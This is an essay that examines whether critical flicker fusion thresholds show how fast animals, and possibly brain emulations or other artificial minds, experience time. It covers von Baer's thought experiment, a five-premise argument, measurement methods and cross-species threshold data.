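# Flicker Fusion Thresholds as Evidence about How Fast Animals and Artificial Minds Experience Time

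## The argument from flicker to experienced time

A light that blinks slowly looks like a string of flashes. As the blinking speeds up, the flashes run together and the light looks steady. The critical flicker fusion frequency (CFF) is the rate at which this happens, in flashes per second (hertz, Hz), at the brightness that gives the highest value. For people it is about 60 Hz. In *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016) trained wild-caught birds to choose between a flickering lamp and a steady one for mealworms, then raised the flicker rate until the birds could no longer tell them apart. Eight pied flycatchers, small songbirds that catch insects in flight, averaged 138 Hz, and the highest result among them was 146 Hz.

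Some researchers conclude from such differences that a second feels longer to the bird than to a person. Bartosz Jura, who works in biocybernetics, has argued that subjective time flows at different rates in different species. Jason Schukraft examined the idea at length in 2020 in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, part of a series on how advocates should divide their resources between kinds of animals. If the idea is right, and if experienced time is proportional to CFF, one second of a flycatcher's life would hold as much experienced time as about 2.4 seconds of a human life (146 Hz divided by 60 Hz). But Boström and colleagues put the human threshold anywhere from 50 to 100 Hz, depending on the size of the light, and the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.5 across that range.

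People often illustrate the claim with slow-motion film. Boström and colleagues published a video of two blue bottle flies chasing each other, first at normal speed and then slowed down, to suggest how the chase might appear to a flycatcher. They wrote about how fast the bird's eyes take in new information and made no claim about its sense of time. Schukraft nevertheless reads the video as a hint that they believe the bird's experience runs faster than ours. That reading is understandable, because a viewer of the slowed film has more time to watch the flies.

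### Von Baer's thought experiment

The idea is much older than the measurements on birds. In October 1860, at the opening of the Russian Entomological Society, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer gave a lecture on how to look at living nature. He said that people use themselves as the standard for measuring space and time. They first measured space in feet, spans and fathoms. The outside world gives them days and years, but their smallest unit of time is how long a person needs to become conscious of a sense impression. Von Baer put this at about a sixth of a second on average and a tenth at the shortest, which gives a person six to ten moments of life per second.

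His evidence was thin and partly autobiographical. One evening in Astrakhan a passing sledge brushed against him, and the next thing he knew he was lying against an earth bank with blood on his face. He had felt the touch but not the fall, and he took this to mean that the fall was over before his consciousness had time to change.

He then turned to animals, whose speed of sensation and movement he thought varied roughly with their pulse. A rabbit's heart beats about twice as fast as a person's and an ox's about half as fast, so he concluded that rabbits experience considerably more than cattle do in the same time. The modern argument makes the same kind of inference from the speed of vision instead of heart rate.

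In the thought experiment, a human life of 80 years shrinks to a thousandth of its length, about 29 days, while pulse and perception run a thousand times faster, so the person loses none of his inner life. He could follow a flying bullet with his eyes. If he were born at new moon, he would see the moon wax and wane once, and in old age he would conclude that the nights would stay dark for good. He would hear of winter much as we hear of ice ages. If the life shrinks by another factor of a thousand, it lasts about forty minutes. A person born at six on a summer evening would then see the sun sink and predict the end of the world. Flowers and grass would never seem to change, and animals would move too slowly for him to see them moving.

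Von Baer also imagined a being a thousand times slower than us. A year would feel to it like less than nine hours, and it would see plants shoot up and the sun race across the sky with a tail of fire. A being a thousand times slower still would have only 189 perceptions in a year. It would see a glowing arc instead of a sun, and night would be at most a brief dimming. Von Baer compared this to a glowing coal swung in a circle, which looks like a ring. This is flicker fusion on the scale of days, because day and night alternate too fast for the creature and the flashes of daylight run together.

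Von Baer wanted to show that nature seems permanent because our measure of time is short, and that change is the deeper truth. He was not making an argument about animal welfare. Because his people were imaginary, he could also stipulate that everything about them sped up together, including heartbeat, senses, thought and lifespan, whereas a flicker threshold measures only how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady.

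William James took up the thought experiment in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), imagining a being that notices 10,000 events in a second where we notice barely ten. He thought it "would be rash to deny" that such cases exist somewhere among animals, apart from the very long lives he also imagined. In support he quoted Herbert Spencer, who supposed that a gnat notices each stroke of its wings as a man notices a quick movement of his arm, and that a given stretch of time must therefore seem much longer to the gnat.

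James was more careful a few lines later, when he tried to explain why a sentence or a short street seems endless to someone who has taken hashish. He used the idea of the specious present, the short stretch of time that a person seems to take in all at once. Suppose the drug lets someone tell ten stages apart where before there was one, and also makes impressions fade ten times as fast. The specious present then feels as long as ever and holds as many distinct events, but it covers only a tenth of the clock time, so everything seems drawn out. If impressions fade faster but discrimination gets no finer, as James thought happened to him in extreme fatigue, the present simply shrinks. On this account, stretching time takes both finer discrimination and faster fading, and a flicker threshold measures at best the first.

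### Clock time, judged duration and felt duration

"How long did it last?" can mean three different things, and the argument only works with one of them.

Clock time is the duration that a physical clock carried by the subject would measure. If an egg boils for three minutes of clock time, that duration is the same whether the cook stares at the pot or reads the paper.

Judged duration is how long someone believes or reports that something lasted. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), gives the example of a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes, at the time and ever after, that it lasted five. She still experiences all six minutes of pain despite her mistake.

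Felt duration is how long an experience feels while it is going on. Mogensen gives the example of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour and who said that it seemed like five minutes before the car stopped, although it took only seconds. The student did not believe that five minutes had passed, so the judged duration was roughly right even though the felt duration was much longer. A report made afterwards may partly reflect memory, however. Experiments also suggest that feeling and judgement can differ. Mogensen cites work by Sylvie Droit-Volet and colleagues in which people's sense of how quickly time was passing was unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute. The two were related for longer periods.

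The argument from flicker depends on a difference in felt duration. If a bird merely misjudged how many seconds had passed, that would not show that it experiences more or less in that time.

This is puzzling because a mind that always runs fast would not notice anything unusual. The student in the skidding car could compare the skid with thousands of ordinary drives, but a flycatcher has never seen a fly at human speed, so flies seem to it to move normally. The slow-motion film is misleading here because it looks slow to a person used to seeing things at human speed. Von Baer's forty-minute man likewise finds the world lifeless rather than sluggish, and assumes it really is lifeless.

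The claim cannot be that time seems to drag for the bird, so Mogensen starts with people. Something changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down or speed up, and its normal value may differ in other kinds of minds. A mind whose normal value matched the one a person has when time seems to slow down would then experience more time per second all its life, without ever feeling that time was slow. A mind's rate of experience is the amount of time it experiences per second of clock time. Whether such a quantity exists is part of the dispute.

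### The five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Species differ in CFF.
2. These differences reflect the temporal resolution of vision, that is, how close together two changes can come before the visual system merges them.
3. Finer visual resolution goes with faster conscious processing.
4. Faster conscious processing means more experienced time per second of clock time.
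5. More experienced time means more welfare, or more harm, from an experience of a given intensity.

Premise 1 requires the gap between 60 and 146 Hz to come from differences between the animals rather than the lights used to test them. The threshold shifts with the brightness, colour and size of the light, with body temperature, and with the part of the retina that the light falls on. A fair comparison therefore uses the highest threshold for each species, measured with similar enough methods. The variation within a species must also be small compared with the gap between species.

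A CFF is measured with one blinking lamp, and premise 2 extends the result to vision in general. For the premise to hold, the flycatcher must also be better than a person at separating the successive positions of a fly, or of a twig that rushes past. There is a biological reason to expect something like this. Small bodies and high metabolic rates make quick responses easier, and Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, hypothesised that they would therefore favour animals that perceive change over finer timescales. Boström and colleagues make a similar case for birds that chase insects and fly fast through dense forest. Resolution differs from latency, the delay between an event and the response to it, so a camera can take many sharp pictures per second and still deliver each one late.

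Premise 3 links the speed of an animal's vision to the speed of its conscious experience. Jura argues that evolution has tuned how long a visual percept lasts in each species, and has probably tuned the other contents of consciousness to match. Schukraft adds that a brain receiving fast visual input has to work faster to keep up, and that if it processes that input consciously, its other conscious processes probably run at a similar pace. This reasoning requires the fine timing detail to reach the animal's consciousness, but the detail could instead feed unconscious reflexes. It also requires the pace of vision to carry over to the other senses and to feelings such as pain.

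The premise requires only that flicker thresholds and rates of experience correlate across species, not that the eye determines the rate of experience. As Rethink Priorities points out, a person's flicker threshold drops when they enter a dim room, but time does not slow down for them, so at most a species' highest threshold could indicate its rate of experience.

Even if the flycatcher's conscious mind does run fast, Premise 4 is still a large step. A second of film at 120 frames per second contains five times as many pictures as a second at 24, but it lasts no longer. A fast mind would have to have more of something in its experience per second, and this would have to make the second longer for the subject rather than just more detailed. Mogensen credits von Baer with the hypothesis that experience is a succession of separate percepts, or perceptual frames, whose pace is our basic measure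 of time. If so, more frames could mean more experienced time. Other theories tie felt duration to other things, such as the speed of thought relative to outside events, and on those theories a flicker threshold may be the wrong thing to measure.

Premise 5 concerns valenced experience, which is experience that feels good or bad. Schukraft holds that if two animals are in equally intense pain for the same clock time, the one with the faster rate of experience suffers more. Ten seconds in a cat's jaws would count as 24 seconds for the flycatcher. This assumes that the amount of suffering is intensity multiplied by felt duration rather than by clock time. The premise also applies only to experience "of a given intensity". If pain were weaker from moment to moment in faster minds, they might suffer no more than slower minds over the same clock time.

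Deriving the figure of 2.4 requires more than the five premises. Each step must also preserve proportions, so that twice the CFF goes with twice the processing speed, twice the experienced time and twice the harm. Schukraft warns that nothing guarantees this, even if CFF tracks experienced time. In a weaker version of the argument, the conclusion is only that the flycatcher has more experienced time per second than a person, by some unknown amount.

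### The further step to artificial minds

A program without eyes has no flicker threshold, but the argument for fast artificial minds can use the known speed of its hardware instead. According to figures Mogensen takes from Robin Hanson, electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons and change their internal states billions of times faster than neurons react. An emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, might then live through many lifetimes in a few hours. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom cite such speeds, among other considerations, in arguing that digital minds could one day account for most welfare.

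Extending the argument to machines is a separate step, because it starts from processing speed and omits the first three premises. It instead assumes that the machine is conscious and that faster hardware speeds up its conscious processing, not only its arithmetic. Like the argument about birds, it then assumes that faster conscious processing means more experienced time, and that more experienced time means more welfare or harm.

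An emulation fits von Baer's story better than the flycatcher does in one respect. If it runs a million times faster than a brain, all its processes speed up by the same factor, as they do for the man von Baer imagined living his whole life in forty minutes. For the flycatcher, only the speed of its vision is known. The case for machines could therefore hold even if flicker thresholds were no evidence about the minds of birds, but it would fail if faster processing added no experienced time or if experienced time made no difference to welfare.

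## What a flicker threshold measures

Researchers measure flicker thresholds by recording from the eye, by training animals to choose between lamps, or by watching a reflex. Published tables often list the results side by side in hertz, but each method tests a different part of the path from the light to the animal's behaviour, and the result also depends on the lamp.

### Recordings, trained choices and reflexes

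An electroretinogram (ERG) records the retina's electrical response to light. The experimenter places an electrode on the eye, shows it a flickering light and raises the frequency until the response no longer stands out from the electrical noise. The animal does not have to learn or do anything, so the method works even on sharks and deep-sea crustaceans. Donner (2021), in *Temporal vision*, a review of how eyes handle time, considers it fair to assume that flicker the eye fails to resolve cannot guide behaviour. If so, the ERG gives an upper limit on the flicker frequency the animal can see under that light. The animal may not see flicker all the way up to that limit, because the signal still has to get through the rest of the visual system.

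A choice test, such as the one with the flycatchers and the mealworms, covers the whole path from eye to decision and is the closest we can come to asking an animal whether it sees flicker. But it takes long training, and an animal that is distracted or not hungry performs just like one that cannot see the flicker.

Even people, who can say what they see, differ in how sure they want to be before they report flicker. To account for this, Fernandez-Alonso, Innes and Read (2023), in *Peripheral Flicker Fusion at High Luminance*, mixed in lights that flickered at 500 Hz, far too fast to see, and counted how often each observer reported flicker in them (false alarms). They calculated each observer's sensitivity as d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who always reports flicker has equal rates of hits and false alarms,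 and so scores zero. The measured threshold also depends on the cutoff and the procedure. They used the usual cutoff, the frequency at which people report flicker half the time. With a cutoff of one time in ten, the highest thresholds were about 10 Hz higher. A quicker procedure that they tried first overestimated thresholds by about 15 Hz.

The reflex method uses a rotating drum with stripes on the inside. Many animals turn their eyes or head to follow the stripes, and the experimenter notes when they stop. The flicker rate at any spot on the retina is the number of stripe pairs per degree multiplied by the drum's speed in degrees per second. In experiments described in *Die Fledermaus*, chicks one to two weeks old followed the stripes best at half a pair per degree and 12 degrees per second, or 6 Hz. To reach higher rates, the experimenter must make the stripes narrower or move them faster.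 The animal may then stop following because the stripes are too fine to see or too fast for its eyes to track, so the highest flicker rate it can follow is hard to determine. The animal needs no training, but a reflex shows only that motion signals reach the muscles of the eye or neck.

Behavioural tests on trained animals often give lower thresholds than ERGs from the same species. In laying hens, behavioural studies put the threshold between 90 and 105 Hz, while physiological responses continue up to 118 or 119 Hz, according to *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*. The gap looks much wider in pigeons. Donner cites ERGs from the 1950s in which pigeons resolved up to 140 Hz, whereas the trained birds in *Symmetry recognition by pigeons* reached 73 Hz under green light. But people reached only 44 Hz with the same green lamp, so the lamp probably gave low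 values for both species and may account for part of the pigeons' gap.

Behavioural flicker thresholds might be lower than those measured from the eye for several reasons. One is that the signal loses more of its fast detail on the way to the brain. *Light adaptation controls visual sensitivity by adjusting the speed and gain* (Rider, Henning and Stockman, 2019) describes a comparison in which people stopped seeing flicker at frequencies that monkey ganglion cells, the cells that carry signals out of the retina, still followed. The researchers who made the comparison attributed this to a slow filter later in the visual pathway. Another reason is that an experimenter can average an ERG over many flashes until a tiny response stands out from the noise. The human brain seems unable to do this. From experiments that added random variation to a flickering light, Donner concludes that people detect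 flicker one cycle at a time, without adding up the signal across cycles.

Behavioral thresholds can also be higher than those from ERGs. The trained mice in *Visual Temporal Contrast Sensitivity in the Behaving Mouse* responded to flicker up to 20 to 40 Hz, depending on the light level, while the mouse ERGs in *The Mongolian gerbil as an advanced model to study cone system physiology* stopped at 30 Hz. The laboratories used different lights, and a recording under a poorly chosen light can easily give a lower threshold than a trained animal reaches under a better one.

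Healy and colleagues and Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues (*A flashing light may not be that flashy*, 2022) compared thresholds across many species and found no significant effect of measurement method. Species differ so much that a 20 Hz gap between methods within one species can easily go undetected in these comparisons. The mix of methods still matters for the argument about experience. Of the 200 values Lafitte and colleagues collected, 153 came from electrical recordings and 47 from behaviour, so most published thresholds describe what an animal's nervous system does rather than what the animal notices.

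### How a slow response hides flicker

When a light-sensitive cell in the retina absorbs a brief flash, a chain of chemical reactions changes the current across its membrane, and this change peaks and then dies away. In monkey cones, which serve daylight vision, the peak comes roughly 35 to 60 milliseconds (ms) after the flash in most of the recordings that Donner reviews. In a warm blowfly in bright light, it comes after 5 ms. In frog rods, which serve vision in dim light, it comes after 3.6 seconds at 11 °C.

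When flashes arrive once a second, a monkey's cone finishes responding to each one well before the next arrives. At 60 flashes a second, a new flash arrives every 17 ms, before the response to the last one has peaked. The responses overlap and add up to a nearly constant signal with a small ripple, which shrinks as the flicker gets faster.

Smoothing alone never removes the ripple. Donner points out that a visual system without noise would have no CFF, because it could detect a ripple of any size. Real cells are noisy, and the threshold is the frequency at which the ripple becomes too small to tell from the noise. It depends on how quickly the ripple shrinks as the frequency rises and on how small a ripple the system can detect. Faster cells raise the threshold because the ripple shrinks more slowly. A more sensitive system also has a higher threshold, even if its cells are no faster.

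Some of the smoothing happens after the cones. Flicker tests on people whose eyes have adapted to darkness imply a response that peaks after about 125 ms, more than twice as long as monkey cones take. Donner reads this as a sign of further smoothing downstream, but also cites a recent study of macaques that found little loss of fast detail between the cones and perception. An ERG used as a proxy for an animal's vision measures the eye's response, so its threshold leaves out any slowing that happens later.

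### Brightness, size, position and temperature

Over a wide range of light levels, a person's flicker threshold rises by about the same number of hertz each time the light becomes ten times stronger. This is the Ferry-Porter law, after two researchers who described it in 1892 and 1902:

threshold = a + b × log₁₀(light intensity)

Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues measured b in five people. They widened each person's right pupil with eye drops and placed a green disc, 5.7 degrees across, 35 degrees to the side of where the person was looking. The threshold rose by an average of 21 Hz for each tenfold increase in light, with individual values from 18 to 25.5 Hz. The law held up to about 6,600 trolands, a unit for the light that reaches the retina. Above that, the average threshold levelled off just below 90 Hz. The newest televisions produce about 13,000 to 32,000 trolands at peak brightness.

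The slope varies with viewing conditions. Donner fits a slope of 16.8 Hz to data from the centre of the retina and cites a range of 10 to 30 Hz depending on retinal position. With a target that stimulated only the red-sensitive cones, the normal observers in *The pattern of retinal ganglion cell dysfunction in Leber hereditary optic neuropathy* gained 9.2 Hz per tenfold increase and levelled off near 40 Hz.

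The logarithm comes from how sensitivity falls as flicker gets faster. Rider and colleagues reanalysed 65 years of flicker measurements from twelve observers and found that sensitivity drops exponentially at high frequencies, falling tenfold with every additional m hertz. This gives log₁₀ A = c − f/m, where f is the frequency, c is a constant and A is one divided by the smallest swing in brightness that the observer can detect. If a lamp's average brightness is I, its brightness can swing by at most I in either direction, from fully dark to twice the average. The threshold is the frequency at which this largest swing is just detectable, so f = m(c + log₁₀ I). Ten times the light allows a swing ten times as large, which raises the threshold by m hertz.

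The threshold rises in brighter light both because there is a larger swing to detect and because the eye responds faster. The larger swing would be the full explanation if the eye kept the same speed and sensitivity at every light level. But eyes become less sensitive in bright light, which keeps them from saturating, and they also speed up. At high frequencies these two changes roughly cancel. By Donner's figures for the centre of the human retina, ten times the light makes the response about 40% faster.

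The flicker fusion threshold falls in dim light. On the line that Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues fitted, the average observer's threshold drops from about 61 Hz at 1,000 trolands to about 40 Hz at 100. This slowing is useful because, when few photons arrive, the eye may have to pool them over a longer time to see anything. A long camera exposure likewise brings out a dim scene but blurs whatever moves. In the dimmest light only the rods respond, and even their threshold does not follow a simple curve, perhaps because their signals travel by two routes at different speeds.

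Donner notes that the behavioural thresholds of birds fall again in very bright light, so a researcher has to test several light levels to find the maximum. In their review, Lafitte and colleagues complain that too few studies do this. Some studies used equipment that could not flicker fast enough for the species, so the reviewers recorded the equipment's limit as a provisional value. Studies with the lowest risk of bias gave higher thresholds than those with a medium risk, which suggests that weaker experiments tend to underestimate what an animal can resolve.

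The threshold also rises with the logarithm of the light's area. Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues tested two of their five participants with a disc 10 degrees across instead of 5.7. These participants' thresholds levelled off at around 100 Hz, but the slope of the line relating threshold to light intensity hardly changed. They interpret the slope as a sign of how fast the eye responds and the height of the line as a sign of how sensitive it is. On that interpretation, the larger disc made the flicker easier to detect by stimulating more cells, while each cell responded as fast as before.

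The threshold depends on where the light falls on the retina, because the outer retina is faster than the centre. Early experiments suggested the opposite, until researchers adjusted the size of the target to cover a similar number of receptors at each position. One classic study found that thresholds in the centre stopped rising at 50 to 60 Hz. The familiar human figure of 60 Hz is therefore typical of central vision and well below the highest threshold people can reach. Comparing it with the flycatcher's 146 Hz sets an ordinary human result against the highest result from the bird with the fastest vision.

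Temperature changes how fast light-sensitive cells respond. Warming an amphibian's cells by 10 °C makes them two to three times faster, and cooling slows mammalian cells even more steeply. Birds and mammals keep their retinas at a nearly constant temperature, and swordfish heat theirs, but for most fish, amphibians, reptiles and insects, a threshold means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature. Donner finds that much of the published data lacks adequate information on both temperature and light level.

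### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of any real eye. Suppose that a visual system smooths its input in three identical stages. Each stage is a leaky store that fills when light arrives and then drains, losing about 63% of its contents in a time τ, its time constant. When a light brightens and dims smoothly at frequency f, one stage passes the fraction 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²) of the flicker. Three stages in a row multiply their effects, so the fraction that survives is:

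(1 + (2πfτ)²)^(−3/2)

Let τ be 10 ms. Then about 61% of the flicker remains at 10 Hz, about 10% at 30 Hz, and less than 2% at 60 Hz. This value of τ is realistic. Rider and colleagues fitted a three-stage filter to recordings from monkey cones, and their results correspond to about 15 ms in the dimmest light used and 8 ms in the brightest.

If the system can detect flicker when as little as 1/50 of it remains, the threshold is about 56 Hz. If it can detect as little as 1/200, the threshold is about 92 Hz. Raising the threshold from 56 to 92 Hz while keeping the detectable fraction at 1/50 would require shortening the time constant to about 6.15 ms.

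| Time constant of each stage | Smallest detectable fraction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1/50 | 56 Hz |
| 10 ms | 1/200 | 92 Hz |
| 6.15 ms | 1/50 | 92 Hz |

Two animals could therefore have the same threshold of 92 Hz even though one has much faster cells. An animal with a threshold of 92 Hz may also be no faster than one with a threshold of 56 Hz, because it may have less noise or combine signals from more cells. In the experiment by Fernandez-Alonso and colleagues, the larger disc raised the threshold while the speed of the response apparently stayed the same. Treating the ratio of two species' thresholds as the ratio of their speeds assumes that both species are about equally good at detecting faint flicker.

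The system in this example also takes in light and puts out a signal continuously, with no frames, yet it has a flicker threshold. So an animal's CFF does not show that its vision comes in separate pictures. Even if the animal did see in separate pictures, its CFF need not equal the number of pictures per second.

People often describe the CFF as the frame rate of an animal's vision, an analogy Donner calls misleading as an account of how eyes process motion. Healy and colleagues offered a reason to take it more literally, arguing that because nerve cells either fire or stay silent, the visual system has to break the continuous stream of light into discrete units. But discrete spikes in single cells don't show that vision has frames, which would require many cells to start and stop gathering light together. A cell can fire at any moment. In an experiment on mice that Donner describes, ganglion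 cells responded repeatedly to the same randomly varying dim light, and the first spike of each burst came at almost the same moment each time, within a few per cent of the duration of a rod's response to a flash.

People can also see things that would be hard to explain if vision ran at 60 frames per second. When two lines appear side by side, one only about 3 ms after the other, people can tell which came first. A frame at 60 Hz would last almost 17 ms, so both lines would usually fall within the same frame and their order would be lost. People can distinguish bright light flickering at 1,000 to 2,000 Hz from steady light if they move their eyes quickly, because the flashes then land on different parts of the retina. This is why a car's LED tail lights can leave a row of separate dots when you glance past them.

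### Resolution, latency and the integration window

An eye has a temporal resolution, a latency, and an integration window, which is the stretch of time over which it pools incoming signals. People might call an eye "fast" or "slow" because of any of these, but a flicker threshold is direct evidence only of its resolution.

The filter in the example could pass on its output after a long delay and still have a threshold of 56 Hz. Conversely, a slow cell can produce a fairly prompt reaction. In the cold, the frog's rods take 3.6 seconds to reach their peak response, but the ganglion cells begin to fire when the rod response has reached only about 1% of its maximum, so the frog can react to a strong enough light within a few hundred milliseconds.

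Experimenters measure the integration window with single pulses of dim light instead of flicker. A longer pulse is easier to see because the eye adds up more light, but only up to a certain duration, which is the window. In the simplest models, a faster response has both a shorter window and a higher resolution. Human data fit this well, because as the light gets brighter, the window shrinks at about the same rate as the response to flicker speeds up.

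The window does not determine the threshold. By the definition Donner uses, the 10 ms filter in the example has a window of about 37 ms, whether its threshold is 56 Hz or 92 Hz. Treating the window as a frame would give 27 frames per second, which matches neither threshold. The eye also keeps some timing information within the window, since people can reliably distinguish pulses of different lengths that both fit inside it, even when the pulses are equally hard to see.

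Temporal resolution may not be a single ability. For the doctoral thesis *Quantifying variation in the temporal resolution of the visual system* (Haarlem, 2025), 31 people took both a flicker test and a two-flash test, in which a white disc appeared for 40 ms, vanished for 10 to 50 ms, and came back. If some people have generally faster vision, those with higher flicker thresholds should also notice shorter gaps. The correlation was in that direction, but at −0.13 it was too weak to distinguish from zero. A modest link could have gone undetected with so few people. The tests also make different demands, since a moment's inattention is enough to miss a gap, while a flickering lamp stays on until the person decides.

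Haarlem also looked at the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles per second that some researchers suspect divides perception into windows. People with a faster resting rhythm tended to notice shorter gaps (a correlation of −0.43), but their flicker thresholds had almost no correlation with the rhythm (0.01). If alpha waves do divide perception into windows, the flicker threshold does not measure their length.

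### How much people differ

Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, measured flicker thresholds in 88 healthy people aged 18 to 35. Each person looked down a dark tube at a white LED and turned a dial until the flicker disappeared, then turned it back from 65 Hz until the flicker returned. Finally, they judged 50 lights at frequencies close to their own limit. The average threshold on this last test was 49.6 Hz, and individual thresholds ranged from 34 to 61 Hz. The researchers estimated that 95% of similar people would fall within about 10.6 Hz of the average, a band 21 Hz wide. They point out that closely related species that live in different light or hunt prey of different speeds differ by about as much.

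The differences between people were fairly stable. Of the 88 people, 49 took the test three times, at least a day apart, and for the last test the correlations between sessions ranged from 0.82 to 0.90. Differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences between sessions for about 10%. Women's thresholds shifted more from session to session than men's, mostly upwards, but the researchers found this only in a follow-up analysis and want to see it replicated.

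Muth, Schipke and colleagues (2025), in *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, found a similar pattern with a handheld device. Thresholds among 174 recreational divers averaged 39.2 Hz, with a standard deviation of 5.1 Hz, and were clearly lower in people over 60. One researcher, aged 82, tested himself on 85 days in a row and averaged 43.4 Hz, with a standard deviation of only 2.1 Hz. Small details of the procedure also changed the results. In a subgroup of 28 divers, thresholds averaged 37.4 Hz when the frequency was decreasing and 35.2 Hz when it was increasing. In another subgroup, who wore diving masks, the average fell from 37.7 to 30.7 Hz when the light struck the eye at an angle.

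The averages of 49.6 and 39.2 Hz come from different lamps, distances and age groups, so they do not show that young people in Dublin see faster than German divers. Comparing people within a single study is fairer, but the test still cannot show why their thresholds differ. The person at 61 Hz may have faster cells than the person at 34 Hz, detect a fainter ripple or be more willing to report flicker. The test therefore does not establish that the first person experiences about 1.8 times as much time per second, as they would if experienced time were proportional to the flicker threshold among people as well as among species.

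## How flicker thresholds differ between species

Flicker thresholds vary far more between species than between people. The giant African snail has a threshold of about 0.6 Hz, so even a light that flashes once a second is too fast for its eye to follow. The common mormon, an Asian swallowtail butterfly, reaches 245 Hz in the species table in Haarlem's thesis. These figures are enough to support the basic form of Premise 1, that species differ in CFF.

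It is less clear what explains these differences. The best-known answer is that small animals with high metabolic rates have higher thresholds. This is close to von Baer's guess that the speed of sensation rises with heart rate, since small animals tend to have fast hearts as well as fast metabolisms. If the rule held closely, a researcher could estimate an animal's threshold from its weight and oxygen use alone.

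### The spread across animal classes

Lafitte and colleagues compared 151 of their values across the seven classes with the most data.

| Class | Values | Average threshold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 26 | 150.6 Hz | 88.2 Hz |
| Birds | 17 | 89.4 Hz | 29.2 Hz |
| Ray-finned fish | 35 | 51.5 Hz | 23.2 Hz |
| Reptiles | 13 | 45.0 Hz | 18.2 Hz |
| Mammals | 19 | 41.6 Hz | 20.0 Hz |
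| Crabs, shrimps and relatives | 29 | 27.2 Hz | 13.7 Hz |
| Sharks and rays | 12 | 26.6 Hz | 12.5 Hz |

Insects had significantly higher thresholds than birds, and birds had significantly higher thresholds than every class below them in the table. Ray-finned fish, reptiles and mammals did not differ reliably from one another.

These averages depend partly on which animals laboratories keep. The full collection has eight values for the house mouse and six for the brown rat, both nocturnal, which probably lowers the mammals' average. Mammals that are active by day can have much higher thresholds, reaching 95 Hz in rhesus macaques and 120 Hz in golden-mantled ground squirrels. Of the 156 species, 133 have only one study each, so a single poor experiment can determine where a species ranks.

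The highest value in the collection, 300 to 500 Hz, comes from the infrared-sensing pit organ of the beetle *Melanophila acuminata*, so it is not evidence about vision. The researchers who recorded it acknowledged that the measurement was not accurate, but Lafitte and colleagues still suggest that it marks a firm upper limit for the animal kingdom. The fastest eyes in Haarlem's table are much slower, with several butterflies between 200 and 245 Hz.

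### Metabolic rate and body size in 34 vertebrates

The rule about small animals with high metabolic rates comes mainly from Healy and colleagues. They gathered thresholds for 34 vertebrates, from a 0.2 g fish to a 354 kg leatherback turtle. They also recorded each species' body mass and its resting metabolic rate per gram, calculated from oxygen consumption. Cold-blooded animals use more oxygen when they are warm, so they adjusted the metabolic rates of fish, amphibians and reptiles to 25 °C. They also sorted the species into those that live in bright light and those that live in dim light, such as nocturnal animals and fish from murky water.

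They then looked for the combination of factors that best predicted the thresholds. Related species can resemble each other simply because they share ancestors, so the method also estimates how much the family tree matters. In this case the best estimate was that it did not matter once the model included the other factors. The result was:

CFF = 118.6 − 0.0002 × mass + 13.2 × log₁₀(metabolic rate) − 41.1 (only in dim light)

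Mass is in grams and metabolic rate in watts per gram. (The mass term is misprinted in the paper's table of coefficients but is correct in the caption to its graph.) The equation accounts for 79% of the variation in thresholds.

According to the equation, an animal with ten times the metabolic rate of another has a threshold 13 Hz higher. An extra kilogram of body mass lowers the threshold by only 0.2 Hz, while living in dim light lowers it by 41 Hz.

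Whether a species lives in bright or dim light alone accounts for about half of the variation in the table. The 19 species from bright light average 75 Hz, and the 15 from dim light average 34 Hz. The two groups hardly overlap, since no species from dim light exceeds 55 Hz and only three from bright light, all sea turtles, fall below 60 Hz.

The effect of body mass depends largely on the sea turtles. Twenty-five of the 34 species weigh less than 10 kg, and for them the mass term changes the predicted threshold by less than 2 Hz. It lowers the prediction by about 26 Hz for the green turtle, 27 Hz for the loggerhead and 71 Hz for the leatherback. The turtles account for nearly half of the variation that remains after the species are split by light level, so a term that lowers the predictions for very heavy animals greatly improves the fit. Among animals from dim light, heavy species do not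 show lower thresholds. The 93 kg lemon shark, at 37 Hz, and the 120 kg harp seal, at 33 Hz, are both close to the average for that group.

The turtle measurements are also weak. Healy and colleagues rated the method as less than ideal for all three, for example because a study might not have tested enough light levels to find the maximum threshold. When they repeated the analysis with this rating as an extra factor, they found the same three predictors.

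Size could also act through metabolism, because metabolic rate per gram falls roughly with the fourth root of body mass. A 10 g animal should therefore use about three times as much energy per gram as a 1 kg animal. According to the equation, this would give the smaller animal a threshold about 7 Hz higher, a small difference compared with the range of 34 to 61 Hz among healthy young people in Dublin.

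The effect of metabolic rate is also hard to separate from that of eye temperature. Most of the animals with high metabolic rates are birds and mammals, while most of those with low rates are cold-blooded, and light-sensitive cells respond faster when they are warm. Among the twelve birds and mammals that live in bright light, the correlation between threshold and the logarithm of metabolic rate is only about 0.18. Twelve species are too few to rule out a real link, but they give little support for applying the rule to birds and mammals, the animals for which people would most like to use it.

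### Where the equation misses

Similar animals can have very different flicker thresholds. The golden-mantled ground squirrel and the American red squirrel both live in North America, weigh about 215 g and are active by day. The red squirrel's threshold is half the ground squirrel's, although the equation gives it a slightly higher one because its metabolic rate is more than twice as high. Both values come from electrical recordings in the same 1961 study, so a difference between laboratories cannot explain the gap.

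The table below sets some of the thresholds beside the equation's predictions.

| Species | Mass | Metabolic rate (W/g) | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 215.5 g | 0.00335 | 86 Hz | 120 Hz |
| American red squirrel | 215 g | 0.00735 | 90 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Budgerigar | 34 g | 0.012 | 93 Hz | 75 Hz |
| Pied flycatcher | 15 g | 0.016 | 95 Hz | 138 Hz |
| Human | 67 kg | 0.00117 | 66 Hz | 60 Hz |
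| Lemon shark | 93 kg | 0.00053 | 16 Hz | 37 Hz |
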